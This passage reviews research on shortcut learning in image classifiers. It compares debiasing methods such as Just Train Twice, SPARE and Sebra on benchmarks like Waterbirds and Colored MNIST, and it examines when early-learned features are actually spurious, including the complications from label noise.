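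Backgrounds can't explain why the network misclassified so many waterbirds on water. Liu and colleagues suspect class imbalance, since only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. When they removed waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Some of the method's success on Waterbirds therefore probably comes from giving the rarer class more weight, which has little to do with shortcuts. Which images were in the error set mattered much less than how many came from each group. Replacing each image with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

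Early mistakes seem to identify the conflicting samples better than later mistakes do. Liu and colleagues compared their method with one that keeps shifting weight to the samples with the highest current loss. That other method had a worst-group accuracy of 75.9% on Waterbirds, and waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the samples it upweighted. Liu and colleagues also tried updating their own error set during the second training with the new network's mistakes. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they updated the set every 50 passes, but 77.1% when they updated it every 10. Once the new network has improved on the conflicting samples, its remaining mistakes identify those samples less well.

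### Why early outputs separate the groups

Liu and colleagues left open why networks stopped early rely so consistently on the spurious feature. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, gave an answer for networks with two layers. In their model of the data, each input is a sum

$$x = v_c + v_s + \xi$$

of a core vector $v_c$, which is the same for every sample in class $c$, a spurious vector $v_s$, which classes can share, and random noise $\xi$. The vectors are at right angles to each other. The proof uses squared loss, and requires that the number of training samples and the width of the network both grow somewhat faster than the input dimension.

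In the first steps of training such a network is nearly linear. After $t$ steps, the core and spurious vectors contribute approximately

$$\kappa t\, c\, \lVert v_c\rVert^2\, \frac{n_c}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \kappa t\, c\, \lVert v_s\rVert^2\, \frac{n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}}{n}$$

to its output. Here $c$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $n$ is the number of samples, $n_c$ is the number in class $c$, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers of samples with the spurious vector $v_s$ in class $c$ and in the other class. The constant $\kappa$ is the same for both features.

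Suppose the two classes are equally large, 95% of each is bias-aligned, and all vectors have length 1. In class $+1$, the core vector contributes 0.5 to the output, in units of $\kappa t$. The spurious vector contributes $0.475 - 0.025 = 0.45$ for an aligned sample and $-0.45$ for a conflicting one. The output is therefore about 0.95 for aligned samples and 0.05 for conflicting ones. If the noise is small compared with this gap, the two groups are easy to tell apart.

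Both outputs are positive, however, so the network already classifies both groups correctly, and an error set would miss the conflicting samples. It catches them only if the spurious contribution is larger than the core one. With balanced classes and a share $a$ of aligned samples, that requires

$$\lVert v_s\rVert^2\,(2a - 1) > \lVert v_c\rVert^2$$

The squared length of the spurious vector must be at least 1.11 times that of the core vector at 95% alignment, and at least five times at 60% alignment.

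*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) derives the same inequality in the kernel setting of the previous section, with unspecified "strengths" in place of squared lengths. If the inequality holds, then for some initial period the expected output is on the correct side for every aligned sample and on the wrong side for every conflicting one. The paper treats the strengths as unknown, so the theorem can't be used to check whether a particular dataset satisfies the inequality.

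Yang and colleagues' separation result requires no such inequality, which is an advantage of looking at outputs instead of counting errors. But it does assume that the core vector is identical throughout a class. Otherwise, a difference in output between two samples of one class need not come from the spurious feature or from noise. For example, gulls and mallards are both waterbirds but don't look alike, so a network might give them different outputs even on identical backgrounds.

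A second theorem applies later in training, at the end of the nearly linear phase. It compares the noise-to-signal ratios of the spurious feature, $R_s$, and the core feature, $R_c$, where each ratio is the feature's spread divided by its length. If the classes are balanced and the minority groups are small enough, the core feature contributes at most about $\sqrt{2}\,R_s/R_c$ to the output for an aligned sample. With $R_s = 0.1$ and $R_c = 1$, this bound is 0.14, while the target output is 1, so the network relies almost entirely on the spurious feature for most of its training samples. This result is also conditional, because the theorem assumes that the spurious feature has the lower noise-to-signal ratio.

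### Clustering in the first epochs

Yang and colleagues turned the separation result into a method called SPARE:

1. Train a network for a short time, usually one or two passes if it starts from weights already trained on other photographs.
2. Within each class, cluster the samples by the network's outputs. A standard score of how compact and well separated the clusters are determines their number.
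3. Give each sample a weight of 1 divided by the size of its cluster, raised to a power that depends on the same score.
4. Train on batches drawn with probabilities proportional to these weights.

If a class splits into clusters of 950 and 50 samples and the power is 1, each sample in the small cluster is 19 times as likely to appear in a batch as each sample in the large one, so both clusters contribute the same number of samples on average. The method works without a large upweighting factor, such as the 100 in Just Train Twice, and does not enlarge the training set.

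SPARE reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, while Just Train Twice reached 83.1% and 81.5% in the same comparison. The gap was larger on UrbanCars, a dataset of urban and country cars in which both the background and a second object, such as a fireplug or a cow, are spurious features. SPARE reached 76.9% there and Just Train Twice 55.8%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to Just Train Twice's error set, which misses many of the minority samples. The few it contains therefore need a heavy weight, and they can carry a shortcut of their own. For example, a set made up mostly of cars on the wrong background may still have the expected object next to nearly every car.

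The researchers also tried SPARE on a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes and no known spurious feature. Among the clusters they examined after 2, 4, 6 and 8 passes, one cluster of insects was mostly insects on green leaves. The network was misclassifying many frogs as insects. After training with SPARE, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 92.3% on the minority group of frogs, and from 91.7% to 92.9% on the minority group of insects. This is the most realistic of these tests, because nobody had deliberately introduced the correlation. But the clustering only split the insect pictures into two groups. The researchers identified the leaf as the difference between them and judged that an insect classifier should not depend on it.

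### Several shortcuts, learned one after another

Dividing samples into aligned and conflicting ones is too coarse when there are several shortcuts. *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks the samples in each class from most spurious cues to fewest. In its example, most cows stand on grass in daylight and most camels stand in a desert at night. A network first separates the two animals by background. If the samples that fit the background rule are removed, it uses the lighting. It learns the animals themselves only after the samples that fit the lighting rule are removed too.

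Sebra automates this. Each epoch goes as follows:

1. Find the samples for which the network now assigns the correct label a probability above a threshold. Remove them from training and put them next in the ranking.
2. Give each remaining sample a weight of $p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the probability of its correct label and $\beta$ is a constant.
3. Train on the remaining samples with these weights.

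The method ranks samples by the epoch in which the network learned them and uses the weights to break ties. Samples left when training ends rank last. The weight has the same form and purpose as the factor $p^q$ in Learning from Failure, so the new part of the method is removing samples.

After the ranking is made, a separate network learns from pairs of samples in the same class. Training pulls the network's representations of two samples together if their ranks differ and pushes them apart if their ranks are equal. The representations of a cow on grass and a cow in the desert should end up close together, which is possible only if they depend less on the background.

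The annotations in UrbanCars give a correct ranking of samples by how many shortcuts they contain. Kappiyath and colleagues measured agreement with this ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The full procedure scored 0.85, compared with 0.79 without the weights. The order in which ordinary ERM learned the samples scored only 0.12, which counts against the learning-speed criterion in its plain form. Kappiyath and colleagues suggest that the easiest feature interferes with the learning of the others, so the order becomes informative only when the procedure intervenes.

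Kappiyath and colleagues explicitly assume a link between learning speed and spuriousness. Under their "Hardness-Spuriosity Symmetry", the harder a sample is to learn, the fewer spurious features it has. In their theorem, they take this as given and derive only the form the weights must have. They tested the assumption on data with known shortcuts, but a drawing of a cow in a blurred photograph would also be hard to learn, whatever its background.

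In the 2025 comparison, Sebra's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 73.8%. Just Train Twice reached 33.3% and Learning from Failure 35.6%, hardly better than ERM at 33.2%. Group DRO reached 75.7%. On a version of CelebA where the task was to recognise a smile and both age and gender were spurious, Sebra reached 65.3% and none of those methods exceeded 39%. Sebra's lead was smaller on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are a shortcut for "contradiction". It reached 72.3% there, compared with 69.1% for Just Train Twice.

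### Choosing a tenth of the data

Fazla and Hashemi use early learning to decide which samples to keep. They note that a single difficulty score for each image combines how unusual the object is with how unusual its background is. For example, a common bird on an unusual background can get a higher score than a rare bird on an ordinary one. They train two networks in sequence to separate these two sources of difficulty.

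The first is a biased network. After every pass, each sample gets the weight

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\text{loss of the sample}}{\text{median loss}}\right)$$

A sample with a tenth of the median loss gets a weight of 0.90, and one with five times the median loss gets 0.007. As with generalized cross-entropy, the samples that the network fits early dominate its later training.

Fazla and Hashemi then freeze this network and train a second one, adding the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second network's scores before computing the loss. If the biased network already assigns 0.99 to the correct one of two labels, the combined prediction is right and the second network has little to learn from the sample. If the biased network assigns it 0.01, the second network must score the correct label 4.6 higher than the other label to bring the combined prediction to even odds. The background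 doesn't help with such samples, so the second network has to learn to use the bird.

Each sample now has two scores, its average loss during the biased network's training and its average loss during the second network's training. (This average is easy to compute and approximates how much a network has to memorize a sample, hence "memorization-guided".) The method clusters the biased network's loss curves to separate high-loss samples from the rest. It selects the high-loss samples first, then fills the remaining places from the other cluster with samples whose second scores range from low (easy) to high (hard). An ordinary ERM network then trains on only the selected samples.

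On Waterbirds, a tenth of the training data is about 480 images, and about 240 images in the full training set are bias-conflicting. If the clustering found all 240, they would make up half of the selected images, compared with 5% of the full training set. Fazla and Hashemi report a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% with this selection. A random tenth of the data gave 62.2%, and a group-balanced tenth, chosen with the true group labels, gave 92.7%. On this dataset, selecting images by their early losses therefore gave nearly all the benefit of using the group labels, without any change to ERM.

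### Distance instead of speed

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, object to methods that treat simple features as spurious, because that assumption fails if the task on Colored MNIST changes from classifying digits to classifying colours. Their own method takes a network already trained with ERM and looks at where the samples lie in its feature space, the space of activations from which the last layer computes the answer. It uses no information about when the network learned anything.

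The method has four steps:

1. Compute the mean position, or centroid, of each class. Mark the samples that lie closer to the centroid of another class than to their own.
2. In each class that has marked samples, average the mean of the marked samples and the mean of the unmarked ones, with equal weight. The result estimates where the centroid would be if the spurious feature were balanced.
3. Learn a rescaling of the features that moves samples towards these corrected centroids.
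4. Retrain the last layer on the rescaled features.

Li and colleagues support the first step with a theorem. In their model, the features of a sample with label $y = \pm 1$ are $(Ba,\, y,\, \delta)$, where $a = \pm 1$ is the spurious attribute, $B$ is its strength and $\delta$ is noise. The attribute matches the label with probability $\rho$. The centroid of class $y$ is then $((2\rho-1)By,\; y,\; 0)$, and the other centroid is its mirror image. Subtracting the squared distances from a sample to the two centroids gives

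$$d = -4\left[(2\rho - 1)B^2\, a y + 1\right]$$

where a positive value means that the sample lies closer to the wrong centroid. For an aligned sample, $ay = 1$ and $d$ is always negative. For a conflicting sample, $ay = -1$, and $d$ is positive exactly when $(2\rho-1)B^2 > 1$.

This is the inequality from the analysis of early errors, with the strength of the core feature set to 1. At 95% alignment, $B^2$ must again exceed 1.11. Distance to a centroid measures something different from learning speed, but in these simple models it identifies the conflicting samples under the same condition, that the spurious feature is sufficiently stronger than the core feature. If the spurious feature is weaker, the method marks no samples and sensibly leaves the features alone. Li and colleagues call their assumption task-independent for this reason.

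In the model, all samples in a class also share the same core feature. But a mislabeled or hard-to-recognise bird could lie near the wrong centroid on any background, and the first step would mark it too. Across four image and text benchmarks and a medical dataset, the method improved worst-group accuracy over ERM by an average of more than 20 percentage points.

### How the results compare

The published comparisons are not very consistent with each other. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent on the two datasets that both Yang and colleagues and Fazla and Hashemi use. Their version of Colored MNIST has five classes, and 99.5% of the samples are aligned.

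| Method | Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues | Waterbirds, Fazla and Hashemi | Colored MNIST, Yang and colleagues | Colored MNIST, Fazla and Hashemi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with balanced classes | 62.8 | 81.2 | 0.0 | 56.6 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 75.2 | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 83.1 | 86.0 | 74.5 | 74.0 |
| SPARE | 91.6 | – | 83.0 | – |
| Selecting a tenth of the data | – | 91.9 | – | 83.4 |
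| Group DRO (with group labels) | 89.9 | 91.4 | 78.5 | 58.7 |

Learning from Failure fails completely on Colored MNIST in one table and beats Just Train Twice in another. Fazla and Hashemi took the figures for both methods and for group DRO from earlier publications, so differences in training set-up may explain some of the conflict. The ERM baseline on Waterbirds differs by 18 points, more than the gain Liu and colleagues reported for Just Train Twice. Small differences between methods in separate papers are therefore weak evidence that one method is better. The 2024 and 2026 methods are within half a point of each other on both datasets, which is less than the variation between repeated runs.

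The larger gaps are more convincing, and they favour the newer methods over those of 2020 and 2021. But all of these figures come from benchmarks where the researchers already knew which feature was spurious and that ERM relied on it. The figures measure how well a method finds the conflicting samples under those conditions.

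## When the feature learned first is the one that was wanted

In the benchmarks compared so far, the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature, so they show how a learning-speed criterion performs when its assumption holds. Premise 2 of the argument was that networks learn harmful spurious features before core ones, but the criterion needs the converse, that whatever a network learns first is harmful. Two experiments meant to show that some spurious features do no harm also show that the converse can be false even if premise 2 is true, because the easy feature is sometimes the one the designer wants.

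### Swapping the target and the bias

Nam and colleagues trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST in which each digit has its own colour in 99% of the images. They first made the digit the target and colour the bias, then reversed the roles. This swap can leave the images as they are and change only about 600 of the 60,000 training labels. They did the same with Corrupted CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of ten kinds of object, each nearly always shown with its own type of image corruption, such as fog or pixelation.

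The table gives accuracy in per cent on balanced test images, where every combination of the two attributes is equally common.

| Target | Bias | Trained on biased data | Trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.34 | 96.41 |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97 | 100.00 |
| Object | Corruption | 22.72 | 80.00 |
| Corruption | Object | 98.34 | 99.62 |

Colour is the easier feature to learn, whether the task is to read digits or to name colours. A rule that marks the easier feature as spurious is therefore right when the task is to read digits, but when the task is to name colours it marks the target itself, which the network has learned almost perfectly.

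These results led Nam and colleagues to distinguish malignant from benign bias. A bias is malignant if a network trained on the biased data does worse on balanced test data than one trained on unbiased data, and benign otherwise. Colour is therefore a malignant bias for a digit classifier, while the digit is a benign bias for a colour classifier.

To apply the definition, a researcher has to name both attributes, decide which is the target, and collect test images in which the two are uncorrelated, along with a second training set without the correlation for comparison. Nam and colleagues could do this for Colored MNIST because they had coloured the digits themselves. A researcher who could do the same for an ordinary dataset would already have the group labels that the learning-speed criterion is supposed to replace.

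Whether a bias is malignant also depends on how strongly it correlates with the target. Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*, compared versions of MNIST in which the background colour matched the digit with different probabilities. Ordinary training reached 89.1% accuracy on balanced data when the probability was 0.990, 72.1% at 0.995, 33.4% at 0.997 and 10.4%, about chance, at 0.999. The colours are no easier to see in the last version than in the first, and only nine images in a thousand change colour between them.

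Barbano and colleagues also estimated how much the networks relied on colour during training. The networks relied on it most in the early epochs, and when the correlations were weaker, they could later move away from it. So even a spurious feature learned early may do only modest harm by the end of training.

### The same digits in two roles

Murali and colleagues made the comparison in their Dominoes experiment using prediction depth, which measures how early in the network the answer for an image settles. They first measured the mean prediction depth of several two-class tasks separately. Then they combined pairs of these tasks into domino images, with the spurious picture on top as before, and trained a ResNet-18 on each combination.

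The tasks were to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1 (MNIST), a coat from a dress (FashionMNIST), an aeroplane from a car (CIFAR-10), and one Japanese character from another (Kuzushiji-MNIST). In a modified version of the last task, one of the two characters always had a small white patch. The final column gives accuracy after the researchers blanked out the top half of each image, averaged over four runs.

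| Spurious half (mean depth) | Core half (mean depth) | Core-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | FashionMNIST (3.9) | 98.95% |
| MNIST (2.2) | FashionMNIST (3.9) | 50.75% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Kuzushiji-MNIST (5.0) | 98.30% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Kuzushiji-MNIST (5.0) | 50.48% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST with patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 68.78% |

The MNIST digits have a mean depth of 2.2 wherever they appear. They are a harmful shortcut when placed above images of clothes, where the network does no better than chance without them, but they are the core feature, which the network should use, when placed below images of aeroplanes and cars. No threshold on depth can therefore classify them correctly in both cases. Comparing the two halves of each image doesn't help either, because the digits are the easier half both times.

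The last row shows that ranking two features by depth is unreliable when their depths are close. The patched characters are shallower than the digits, yet core-only accuracy was well above chance, with a spread of 20 percentage points between runs. Murali and colleagues report that networks with different starting weights came to rely on different halves. The gap in mean depth was 1.1 for this pair, compared with 1.7 for digits and clothes.

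### Defining harm by intervention

Murali and colleagues also give a formal definition of harm. Let $\Psi(X, y)$ be the difficulty, for a given model, of predicting the label $y$ from the image $X$ in the training data. Mean prediction depth is one way to measure it. A spurious feature $s$ is harmful if

$$\Psi(X, y) < \Psi(X, y \mid \text{do}(s))$$

The operator $\text{do}(s)$ denotes an intervention that sets $s$ without regard to the label, which breaks the correlation between them. The spurious feature is harmful if the task becomes harder once the feature no longer predicts the label.

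One of their experiments comes close to this intervention. They trained a network to tell cows from birds on photographs in which 90% of the cows stood on grass and 90% of the birds were on water. Many images had a prediction depth of one layer, and accuracy was 59.9% on test photographs with the backgrounds reversed. When they balanced the training set so that each animal appeared equally often on each background, the depths moved towards the later layers and test accuracy rose to 80.2%. To balance the set, they needed to know that the background was the feature to balance and which background each photograph had.

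The inequality cannot identify a spurious feature, because it can also hold for a core feature. In the dominoes with digits below and aeroplanes or cars above, if the researchers assigned the digits at random, the network would have to predict the label from the vehicles, and the mean depth would rise from about 2.2 to about 6.8. The inequality therefore holds for the digits, although the designer wants the network to use them. By the inequality alone, the digits would count as harmful. The definition excludes them only because it is limited to spurious features, which Murali and colleagues define as features uncorrelated with the label in the test data. The inequality then sorts those features into harmful and harmless ones.

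The two definitions of harm can also disagree. The label is easier to predict from the white patch than from the digit, so the patch should count as harmful under the inequality. Under Nam and colleagues' definition, it would be malignant in the runs where the network came to rely on the patch and roughly benign in the others.

### Suppressing the target by mistake

Wrongly judging a feature to be spurious matters most when a method acts directly on that feature. Barbano and colleagues first train an ordinary network and cluster the training images by its representations of them, treating each cluster as one value of the bias. They then train a second network with an extra loss term that pushes apart the representations of images in the same cluster and pulls together those of images that share a class but come from different clusters.

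If the clusters follow background colour, the extra term makes the second network less dependent on colour. But if the first network has learned the digit, each cluster is a digit class. The extra term then works against the task, because it pushes apart pictures of the same digit and there are no pictures of that digit in other clusters to pull together.

Barbano and colleagues describe this danger as a worst case, along with training data that contain no bias. They avoid it by choosing the strength of the extra term on an unbiased validation set, but building that set requires knowing which attribute to balance.

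Their results may show a mild form of the problem. With a correlation of 0.990, clusters taken from the end of training gave an accuracy of 88.05%, about a point below ordinary training. Clusters taken after 10 epochs, when the network depended more on colour, gave 93.48%.

### Early learning as a good sign

Many researchers give simplicity bias as a reason why neural networks work on new data. A large network can memorize its training set, including any wrong labels, so it could fit the data without learning any rule that applies to new data. If networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples, that helps explain why they usually do better on new data than memorization alone would allow.

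Nam and colleagues cite experiments in which Arpit and colleagues trained networks on data with some incorrect labels. The networks learned the patterns common to correctly labeled samples first and fitted the incorrectly labeled samples later, so on such data the patterns learned early are the ones worth keeping.

This has led two fields to opposite rules of thumb, as Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*. Researchers who work with unreliable labels trust low-loss samples. Co-teaching, for example, trains two networks side by side and selects low-loss samples as probably clean. Researchers who work on shortcuts concentrate on high-loss samples, because the network has probably used a shortcut to fit the others. Both fields use generalized cross-entropy, which Learning from Failure borrowed from work on wrong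 labels.

Both rules can succeed on suitable data. A simple pattern that holds for nearly all the training samples may be what the designer wanted or a shortcut, and its simplicity doesn't show which. The disagreement is over the exceptions, which are errors if the pattern is the wanted one and the most informative samples if it is a shortcut.

### The samples that remain

The exceptions suggest a better criterion. In the loss curves of Nam and colleagues, the network fit the conflicting samples later than the aligned ones when the target was the digit, but not when it was colour. A more careful rule would therefore treat an early feature as suspect only if the samples it does not account for are fitted late and have something in common besides being hard.

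The amended rule is the best reply to the converse objection. It gives the right answer for both versions of Colored MNIST without needing group labels. Learning from Failure already does something similar. If colour is the target, both of its networks should fit nearly every sample equally well. Its weighting formula then gives each sample a weight of about one half, which leaves ordinary training more or less unchanged.

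The reply works only if the shortcut fails on some training samples, which Nam and colleagues explicitly assume. The domino dataset has no such samples, because the two halves agree in every training image. A network that relies on the digits above the clothes fits all of its training data early, so the amended rule would classify the shortcut as harmless.

Which samples count as late also depends partly on when training is stopped. *Say My Name* (2024) tracked a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and compared its outputs for waterbirds on water with those for waterbirds on land. The two groups separated clearly at epoch 6, when the network misclassified many of the waterbirds on land. By epoch 10 this peak of wrong answers had disappeared. A researcher without group labels has to choose the stopping time some other way.

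### Wrong labels

Even with a good stopping time, a network might fit a sample late because its label is wrong rather than because of a shortcut. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) observes that mislabeled and bias-conflicting samples are both minorities that contradict the dominant features a model has learned, and uses a tool designed to detect label errors to look for the bias-conflicting ones. If the same tool finds both kinds of sample, a researcher needs further evidence to tell them apart.

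A simple calculation shows how serious the confusion can be. Suppose there are two classes, a share $q$ of the samples is bias-conflicting, and a random share $p$ of all labels is wrong. A network that relies entirely on the spurious feature will misclassify the conflicting samples with correct labels and the aligned samples with incorrect ones. The share of its mistakes that are correctly labeled conflicting samples is

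$$\frac{q(1-p)}{q(1-p) + (1-q)p}$$

When the rate of wrong labels equals the rate of bias-conflicting images, exactly half of the error set is mislabeled. In the Waterbirds training set, 240 of the 4,795 images are bias-conflicting. With 10% wrong labels, the error set would contain about 216 correctly labeled conflicting images and 456 mislabeled aligned ones. The other 24 conflicting images would be missing because their wrong labels agree with the background.

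On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice makes 100 copies of each image in its error set. With the error set just described, about 64% of the images in the second training set would have a wrong label. Making fewer copies would reduce this share, but it would also weaken the correction for the background.

Real networks also learn something about the bird, so the exact numbers would differ, but experiments support the same conclusion. Oh and colleagues found that, on both Waterbirds and CelebA, 10% label noise was enough to impair methods based on high loss. They cite estimates that up to 40% of the labels in human-annotated image datasets can be wrong.

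Coherence doesn't solve this problem, even when the label errors are random. For example, one picture might show a gull over the ocean, mislabeled "landbird", and another a woodpecker over the ocean, correctly labeled "landbird". A network that has learned only the background represents both pictures as water, and both have the same label. Clustering its outputs cannot separate them, because they differ in the bird, which the network hasn't learned yet.

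Training the first network to resist bad labels doesn't help either, as Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*. If the network doesn't fit a wrong label, it predicts a different one, so the sample goes into the error set. Mislabeled majority samples then dominate the set. The problem is worse in methods that keep only the highest-loss samples, since those are the most likely to be mislabeled.

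### Repairs for noisy labels

Oh and colleagues use uncertainty instead of loss. They measure it by the entropy of the network's prediction, which doesn't depend on the label. If a network gives the mislabeled gull a 0.99 probability of being a waterbird, the loss is high but the entropy is only 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for a probability of 0.5. In their simplified model, samples with high loss are more likely than average to be mislabeled, but samples with high entropy are not.

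This works only if the network is unsure about the conflicting samples. A network that has learned only the background is confidently wrong about them, so its entropy is low on them too. Oh and colleagues therefore train their first network with a penalty on overconfidence and a loss that is robust to wrong labels. Learning from Failure instead pushes its biased network towards complete reliance on the shortcut.

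High entropy can also be a sign of a wrong label. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports that on photographs of skin lesions, entropy fell steadily during training for correctly labeled images and remained high for mislabeled ones. The paper proposes using entropy to detect label errors. Oh and colleagues anticipated this kind of conflict, noting that entropy can rise on mislabeled samples when a network begins to memorize them, and they try to prevent memorization for that reason. The meaning of high entropy therefore depends on how the network was trained.

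Stromberg and colleagues first correct the labels by giving each image the majority label of its nearest neighbours in a trained network's representation, then apply an existing debiasing method. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, about 80% of an image's neighbours should have correct labels, so the majority is usually right. This assumes that the representation groups images by class. If it grouped them by background, the neighbours of a gull in a forest would mostly be landbirds, and the correction would give the gull the wrong label. Their representation comes from a network trained on clean labels, though they expect it to tolerate some noise.

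The method in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reweights a held-out set of samples that have no group labels. Its worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the class labels in that set were wrong. But the method chooses the weights using a separate, clean set that does have group labels. The paper recommends spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of this second set, which is sensible but gives up the aim of doing without group labels.

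### Rare but legitimate cases

When the labels are correct, a detector does less harm by flagging images that don't conflict with the bias. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a detector that tests a fully trained network's sensitivity to perturbation and doesn't use the timing of learning. On Waterbirds it flagged 462 images. Of these, 169 were bias-conflicting, about 70% of each minority group, and the other 293 came from the majority groups. The paper argues that giving extra weight to a majority image is far less harmful than missing a minority one. That is plausible for a correctly labeled gull over the ocean, since training on it more often still teaches the network something true.

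The same defence covers unusual members of a class, which a network may also fit late. Their labels are right, and extra training on them may well help. But they count against the amended rule as a test of whether the early feature is spurious, because a small subclass can be coherent and still lack a core feature that most of the class shares.

The "spurious cue score" in the mathematical model of Oh and colleagues does not distinguish spurious features from core ones. A sample's score is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much more common it is in one class than in the other. In their example, a green pasture appears behind 98% of cows and 5% of camels, so the background contributes $0.98 - 0.05 = 0.93$ to the score of a cow on grass and $-0.93$ to that of a cow in the desert. If horns were visible on 80% of cows and 1% of camels, they would contribute 0.79 to the score of a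 horned cow and $-0.79$ to that of a hornless one. Oh and colleagues prove that uncertain samples tend to be atypical of their class, and an animal can be atypical because of its surroundings or its body.

Choosing training samples by hardness alone can also do worse than choosing them at random. Fazla and Hashemi tested a standard difficulty score, which measures how far a network's output is from the label, by training on only the hardest tenth of each dataset. On Waterbirds, where the exceptions are rare birds on the wrong background, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.1%, compared with 62.2% for a random tenth. On MetaShift, another image benchmark, it gave 35.2%, compared with 66.0%. The hardest MetaShift images may have been atypical for reasons unrelated to the spurious feature, or they may have included so many images that conflicted with the spurious correlation that it reversed.

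Murali and colleagues trained a network to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random healthy one. The AUC was 0.94 when the patients had a chest drain and 0.74 when they did not. Patients without a drain, who have not yet been treated, form a coherent group on which the network does worse, so the amended rule would correctly treat the drain as suspect.

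In a dataset without drains, most patients might have a large pocket of air beside the lung and a few might have a thin one. The network would probably learn the large pockets first and fit the thin ones late. The late samples would again be coherent, correctly labeled and medically important, and more training on them would be worthwhile in both datasets. But under the amended rule, the large pocket of air would be suspect, even though it is a direct sign of the disease.

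## When a spurious feature is learned late or alongside the core feature

A learning-speed criterion can miss spurious features as well as flag features that the designer wants. It can miss a spurious feature when the network learns it after the core feature or at about the same time. Qiu and colleagues examined such cases with artificial data in which they could set each feature's complexity exactly.

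### Parities and staircases

Each input is a list of $n$ numbers, all +1 or −1. The core feature $f_c$ depends on $c$ of these numbers and always equals the label. The spurious feature $f_s$ depends on $s$ other numbers, and the rest are noise. The two features agree on a share $\lambda$ of the samples, which are called bias-aligned. A $\lambda$ of 0.5 would mean no correlation, and in Waterbirds $\lambda$ is 0.95.

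Qiu and colleagues used two kinds of function for the features. One is a parity of degree $d$, which multiplies $d$ of the numbers together. If any one of them is unknown, the others carry no information about the product, so a network can't learn a parity one number at a time. The XOR rule that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed is a parity of degree 2 with the sign reversed.

A staircase function of degree $d$ is the sign of a sum:

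$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_d$$

In a staircase function, $x_1$ alone predicts the answer better than chance, and each longer product improves the prediction. Networks learn the products from shortest to longest. The time they need grows polynomially with the degree, while for parities it grows exponentially. Qiu and colleagues argue that staircases are closer to real data, where learning simple patterns also helps a network learn complex ones.

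### Which parity gets a head start

Suppose that both features are parities and the network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. At the start of training, the gradients on the spurious and core inputs differ from those on the noise inputs. For a suitable set of neurons, the sizes of these gaps are

$$\text{spurious: } \left(\lambda - \tfrac12\right)\left|\xi_{s-1} - \xi_{s+1}\right| \qquad \text{core: } \tfrac12\left|\xi_{c-1} - \xi_{c+1}\right|$$

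Here $\xi_k$ is the correlation between the majority vote of all $n$ numbers and the product of $k$ of them. The majority vote matters because a neuron with equal weights on all its inputs is active when most of them are +1. The size of $\xi_k$ is roughly $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, which shrinks quickly as $k$ grows.

Take 21 numbers, a spurious parity of degree 2 and a core parity of degree 4. The two differences in $\xi$ are then 0.185 and 0.011. At $\lambda = 0.95$ the spurious gap is $0.45 \times 0.185 = 0.083$ and the core gap is $0.5 \times 0.011 = 0.0055$, so the spurious feature starts with a signal about 15 times as strong. It has the stronger signal whenever

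$$2\lambda - 1 > \frac{\left|\xi_{c-1} - \xi_{c+1}\right|}{\left|\xi_{s-1} - \xi_{s+1}\right|}$$

which in this example means any $\lambda$ above about 0.53. If the spurious parity also has degree 4, the right-hand side is 1 and the condition fails for every $\lambda$ below 1. The spurious signal is then 90% as strong as the core signal at $\lambda = 0.95$, and 20% as strong at $\lambda = 0.6$.

With parities, a small difference in complexity gives the spurious feature a large lead unless the correlation is very weak, and equal complexity removes the lead. These formulas describe only the first gradient step, and Qiu and colleagues do not fully analyze the training that follows.

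### How a shortcut slows the core feature

They do analyse the stage at which the network has learned only the spurious parity. Such a network does best by assigning probability $\lambda$ to the label that the spurious feature indicates. At $\lambda = 0.95$, this gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on aligned samples and 0.05 on conflicting ones.

Under cross-entropy, each sample's push towards its correct label is 1 minus that probability. This is 0.05 for the aligned samples, which make up 95% of the data, and 0.95 for the conflicting ones, which make up 5%. The average push is

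$$0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$$

An untrained network would assign 0.5 to every label, so the average push would be 0.5. The gradient towards the core feature is therefore $0.095/0.5 = 0.19$ times what it would be without the spurious correlation. In general the factor is $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which is 0.96 at $\lambda = 0.6$, 0.64 at 0.8 and 0.04 at 0.99.

In the experiments, the time to learn the core feature changed little until $\lambda$ reached about 0.8, then rose steeply. With unlimited fresh samples, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at $\lambda = 0.99$. On limited datasets, slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse final performance.

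### When the network learns both at once

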